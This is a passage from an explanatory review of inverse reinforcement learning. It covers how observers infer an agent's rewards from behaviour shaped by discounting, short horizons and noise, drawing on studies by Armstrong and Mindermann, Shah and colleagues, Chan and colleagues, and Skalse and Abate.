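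1. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the rewards produces it. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A degenerate pair needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the rewards". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. A pair that people would consider reasonable contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, so it is more complex.
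4. A prior that favours simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one.

They prove the first two steps for any programming language with short basic operations. They conjecture the third, citing an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of such effects for every product.

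That alone doesn't make the reasonable pair more complex than the others, since these effects show up in behaviour and every compatible pair must reproduce them. The reasonable pair needs extra information only if the policy doesn't determine which parts of behaviour are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, because people's judgements about which parts are errors vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and in one study some people changed their minds about which answer to a choice problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other answer.

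The conjecture is less convincing for simple agents. A naive discounter's planner takes a few lines to write down, but a table of its policy across thousands of different problems would be huge. The shortest program for the policy may therefore consist of the planner and the rewards, and a degenerate pair would then be that program plus a few instructions. If those instructions take 20 bits, the true pair's prior probability is about a million times the degenerate pair's. This is consistent with the proved steps, which show only that the degenerate pairs are at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair.

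Simplicity does much less to rule out the reversed pair, because a program that picks the worst option is about as long as one that picks the best, and changing the signs of the rewards adds almost nothing to its length. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it applies to both simple agents and people.

### Other ways to choose a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann consider three ways to repair the simplicity prior, but each still allows degenerate solutions. The first counts running time as well as program length, because the greedy planner may have to run the whole policy once for each action it considers. However, the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and a greedy planner that receives the program for its rewards can take a shortcut. The second limits the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards, but the greedy pair has a very simple planner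 and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible rewards. The third requires the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex, which excludes the three degenerate pairs but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which she wanted.

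People's eye movements and response times while playing board games are evidence of this kind. But to use it, the observer has to know what the recorded activity means, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is difficult when the program is a human brain.

They also ask how people can judge one another's preferences and often agree. They answer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these. Evans and colleagues' model makes similar assumptions. It includes only consistent, naive and sophisticated agents, so it gives no probability to a planner that seeks out the worst plan. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Evans and colleagues' inference, but some of the observer's conclusions come from the list of agents rather than from the behaviour.

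### Training a network to plan like the agent

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how many assumptions an observer needs to learn a planner. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. An observer with only this assumption still can't distinguish an agent that maximises its rewards from one that minimises the opposite rewards, because the two behave alike in every environment. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks or that the agent plans nearly optimally.

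The planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network built to imitate the step-by-step calculation of values. It takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a probability for each move. When the rewards are known, gradient methods can train the network to reproduce an agent's behaviour. The same methods can also be used to adjust the rewards, with the network held fixed, until its moves match the agent's.

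The simulated agents moved around random 14-by-14 maps with seven rewarded or penalised squares. There were six types of agent: optimal, naive, sophisticated, myopic, overconfident and underconfident. The last two misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed. Each type had a version with softmax noise and one without. The researchers used 8,000 policies from each agent, each for a different map.

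When rewards were known for 7,000 policies, the network learned the planner from those policies and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 policies. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks to imitate either optimal or softmax agents and didn't let them adapt.

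The score is the reward an optimal planner would obtain by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the scores when the network is replaced with an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning.

| Agent | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes softmax | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known | Exact calculation |
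|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Myopic, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Average of all 12 agents | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

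Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. Their full results support this conclusion only for agents without noise. For an optimal agent, the exact calculation scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planner with known rewards scored 86.9. When the naive agent's choices became noisy, the exact calculation fell from 96.1 to 47.7 per cent, while the learned planner with known rewards rose to 98.5.

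The researchers suggest that the exact calculation scored highly for noise-free discounters because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and an optimal planner needs to know little else to score well. The high scores therefore don't mean that the calculation modelled these agents correctly. Assuming optimal planning would not have this advantage in a problem like the gym, where the naive agent never reaches the benefits.

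The assumption of near-optimal planning was essential. Without the initial training on optimal agents, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent.

These results date from 2019, and better networks would narrow the gap to the exact calculation. The amount of data needed is a more lasting obstacle, since nobody has 7,000 complete policies from one person with the rewards attached. The network can help an observer infer what the agent wants, but its output doesn't include whether the agent is naive, how steeply it discounts (k) or how far ahead it plans (n), so these would have to be inferred separately.

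### What it costs to assume the wrong planner

Most observers have to assume a planner, and the gym problem shows what can happen if they assume the wrong one. Suppose the agent is a naive discounter with k = 1 and the benefits are worth 30 to it. The observer knows the other rewards and considers four equally likely values for the benefits. The agent buys the membership and goes home. The table gives the observer's conclusions under two assumptions about the planner, both with α = 1. The patient planner doesn't discount and plans over the whole problem.

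| Benefits | Prior | Posterior, assuming a patient planner | Posterior, assuming a naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.000003 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.25 | near 0 | 0.02 |

Inference with the correct model roughly doubles the probability of the true value, while inference with the wrong model reduces it to nearly zero. An observer with the wrong model would therefore have been more accurate keeping its prior than updating on the agent's behaviour.

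In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect in simulations. They created each bias by changing one part of the equation that defines an optimal agent's values. One of their myopic agents, for example, computes values only h steps ahead. They then applied exact Bayesian inference to the agents' behaviour in 20 small random problems, each with 64 possible reward functions.

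Their measure was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives the true reward function. In the gym example, the log loss was 1.39 before the observer watched the agent, 0.71 afterwards with the correct model and 12.7 with the wrong one. In the random problems and in a driving simulation, treating a biased agent as noisily rational could be worse than keeping the prior. The harm from the wrong model was also much greater than the differences between biases.

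Some of this harm comes from overconfidence. Chan and colleagues fixed the assumed noise at α = 10, and log loss heavily penalises an observer who is confident and wrong. If the observer at the gym assumes a patient but very careless planner, with α = 0.1, the true value has a probability of 0.20, which is still below the prior but far above 0.000003. An observer who also infers the noise, as Evans and colleagues do, therefore has some protection against a wrong planner, but will overestimate the noise.

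Observers with a roughly correct model of the agent often inferred its rewards much better than those who assumed noisy rationality. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even with the wrong value for its strength. Chan and colleagues also tested two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and steep exponential discounting. An observer who mistook one for the other still inferred the rewards better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So an observer who can't tell a short horizon from steep discounting may still learn what the agent wants, at least if the discounting is exponential.

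The simulations are less informative about the naive and sophisticated agents. Chan and colleagues included hyperbolic discounting, but in a form where each state's value depends only on the next state's value. Such an agent correctly predicts what it will do and has no reason to abandon its plans, so its behaviour doesn't show what happens when an observer misreads a broken plan.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study of forgetful agents also specified the type of limitation and inferred only its strength.

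### Why a known bias can be informative

As in the table, an observer with the correct model can learn from an agent's mistake. Let b be the value of the benefits and suppose that nobody makes random slips. A patient agent that sees the whole problem exercises if b is above 17 and otherwise goes home. A naive discounter with k = 1 goes home at once if b is below 27, buys the membership and then gives up if b is between 27 and 32, and exercises if b is above 32. An observer who knows about the discounting and sees the agent give up can therefore place b within a range of five units, whereas seeing a patient agent exercise would show only that b was above 17.

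A bias doesn't always have this effect. A sophisticated discounter with the same k either goes home, if b is below 32, or exercises, if b is above 32, so its behaviour reveals about as much as the patient agent's does.

Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a driving simulation. A car had to merge into traffic, and the observer considered four reward functions that differed in the weight they gave to speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the log loss was 1.383, almost the same as for guessing among the four (1.386). With a horizon of three steps, drivers with enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what we would expect from narrowing four possibilities to two.

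They also proved that there are problems in which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards, while some irrational planner's behaviour reveals them completely. In the random problems, even the ordinary softmax agent did better than the perfectly rational one, and all but one of the biases they tested beat perfect rationality at some strength. But the comparison used the best setting for each bias, and extreme strengths often made inference worse. Real people's biases may not have the most informative strength, so these results don't show that biased people are generally easier to understand.

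The observer also needs a precise model of the bias to gain this advantage. In one of the gridworld examples, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one farther away. An observer who knows the agent's horizon learns that the nearby reward is positive but nothing about the distant one, while an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

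### Better predictions, worse preferences

Checking a model's predictions often fails to reveal that the model is wrong, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a 2017 blog post on misspecified models. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal, it might predict only 98. An observer who chose the model with more correct predictions would then infer the wrong preference.

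An error about the planning horizon leads to the same conclusion. If the observer assumes that she looks only ten days ahead, the goal can't explain anything she does before day 90, so the observer has to explain those days by assuming that she likes the task. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears. Someone who wanted the goal would take the shortcut, but the model that best fitted the first 100 days predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

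The available data can make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that online services have long records of individual people, but only of what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every day but leave out the exam she was preparing for. Other data sets contain only brief observations of many people, which can't show whether any one of them changed her mind.

One objection is that the details of behaviour would reveal the goal. For example, the student might concentrate on the exam topics, which someone reading for pleasure would have no reason to do. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but not reliable. They compare it to the language models of the time, which predicted text better by treating it as a plain sequence of words than by using the grammatical structure that linguists knew was there.

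The results of Shah and colleagues contain a striking example, although they don't discuss it in these terms. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves when the walls changed and the rewards stayed the same. For the naive discounter without noise, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, without initial training on optimal agents | 71.1% | 2.6% |
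| Learned planner, with initial training on optimal agents | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Exact calculation | 24.9% | 96.1% |

Choosing among these three methods by how accurately they predicted the agent's moves would have selected the worst one for inferring its preferences. That method recovered almost nothing about what the agent wanted, while the least accurate one recovered the most. The accuracies were low partly because several moves are often equally good, so a method can predict the wrong move even with the correct goal.

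Even perfect predictions in every possible situation are sometimes not enough to establish what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. Unlike Fred, who buys nicotine patches, Bob never does anything to suggest that he wants to quit. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of circumstances, but it may still be wrong about his values. Some researchers propose giving more weight to choices that people make after careful reflection, which amounts to a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

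### A slightly wrong discount rate

The simulations show that a wrong model can do harm, but not which errors are safe. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out mathematically for an observer with unlimited data. They ask whether the inferred rewards are guaranteed to rank all policies as the true rewards do, or at least to have the same optimal policies.

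An observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong about α and still get the ranking right, because the error only multiplies all the rewards by a positive number. Any other kind of error can change the ranking. If the observer needs only the optimal policies, many more errors are harmless. The softmax model then works for any agent that takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best action most often in every state, but it isn't guaranteed to work for other agents. Fred doesn't meet the second condition, because he smokes more often than he abstains.

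An error in the discount rate is not safe even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the rate is not guaranteed to lead to similar rewards, although the researchers had expected in 2022 that it would. The main exception is when the observer knows that only one transition between states has a non-zero reward, because the discount rate then does not affect which policies are optimal.

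Suppose an agent can accept an offer that brings a reward r now and q one step later, or refuse it and get nothing. The agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.95, and its choices reveal that it values the offer at 1. If the observer knows the discount rate, every pair of rewards that fits has r + 0.95q = 1, so the observer may not know r or q but can be sure that the agent should accept. If the observer assumes γ = 0.96, the rewards that fit have r + 0.96q = 1. At the agent's actual rate, these are worth

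r + 0.95q = 1 − 0.01q.

If the observer settles on q = 1,000 and r = −959, the offer appears to be worth −9, and the observer wrongly concludes that the agent should refuse. A smaller error in the rate leads to the same mistake if q is larger. With γ = 0.951, the conclusion is wrong for any q above 1,000.

The general theorem uses a scale for the difference between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank all policies identically to 1 when their rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one at all, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds for softmax and perfectly optimal agents, in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the chances of moving from one state to another.

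These are worst cases. If the observer in the example knows that q is at most 50, the offer is worth at least 0.5 and the advice is right. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but warn that the limits must not exclude the true rewards. A Bayesian prior that makes extreme rewards improbable has a similar effect. This may be one reason why the simulated observers of Chan and colleagues, which considered only a few moderate rewards, did fairly well even when they assumed the wrong strength of bias.

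Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed policy, such as those from watching for a limited time. Again, no guarantee is possible for softmax agents or for any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards. This is less serious than it sounds, because the measure ignores the size of the rewards. With α = 1, an agent that prefers one action by 0.02 chooses it 50.5 per cent of the time, so an error of just over half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts that as a complete failure, although the agent would hardly notice the difference.

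The 2024 paper left open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic agents. Either way, an observer who wrongly assumed exponential discounting could not detect the error from a single problem, because at any discount rate, every softmax policy has some reward function that fits it.

### When a shorter horizon works better

A deliberate error sometimes improves the inference, which is surprising if even a tiny error can ruin it. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found that assuming a shorter planning horizon than the true one reduces computation and often gives better results.

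They attribute this to *overfitting*, in which a flexible model fits chance features of a small sample. The assumed horizon limits how complex the model's set of policies can be. Suppose the observer has a few recordings of a driver, who takes a detour by mistake in one of them. With a long horizon, the model has more ways to arrange distant rewards so that the detour looks deliberate. A shorter horizon allows fewer policies, so the model is more likely to leave the detour unexplained.

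This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, which are for the worst case and assume the observer knows the exact policy. An observer with little data can err because the horizon is wrong or because the sample is unrepresentative. A shorter horizon may reduce the sampling error by more than it increases the error from the wrong horizon. More data reduces the sampling error, but the error from the wrong horizon remains.

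Xu and colleagues propose learning the horizon together with the rewards instead of fixing it in advance. This resembles adding n to the description of the agent, but the horizon that gives the most accurate rewards from a small sample may be well below the number of steps the agent considers. For example, a horizon of four steps may give the best results from a handful of recordings even if the driver plans ten steps ahead.
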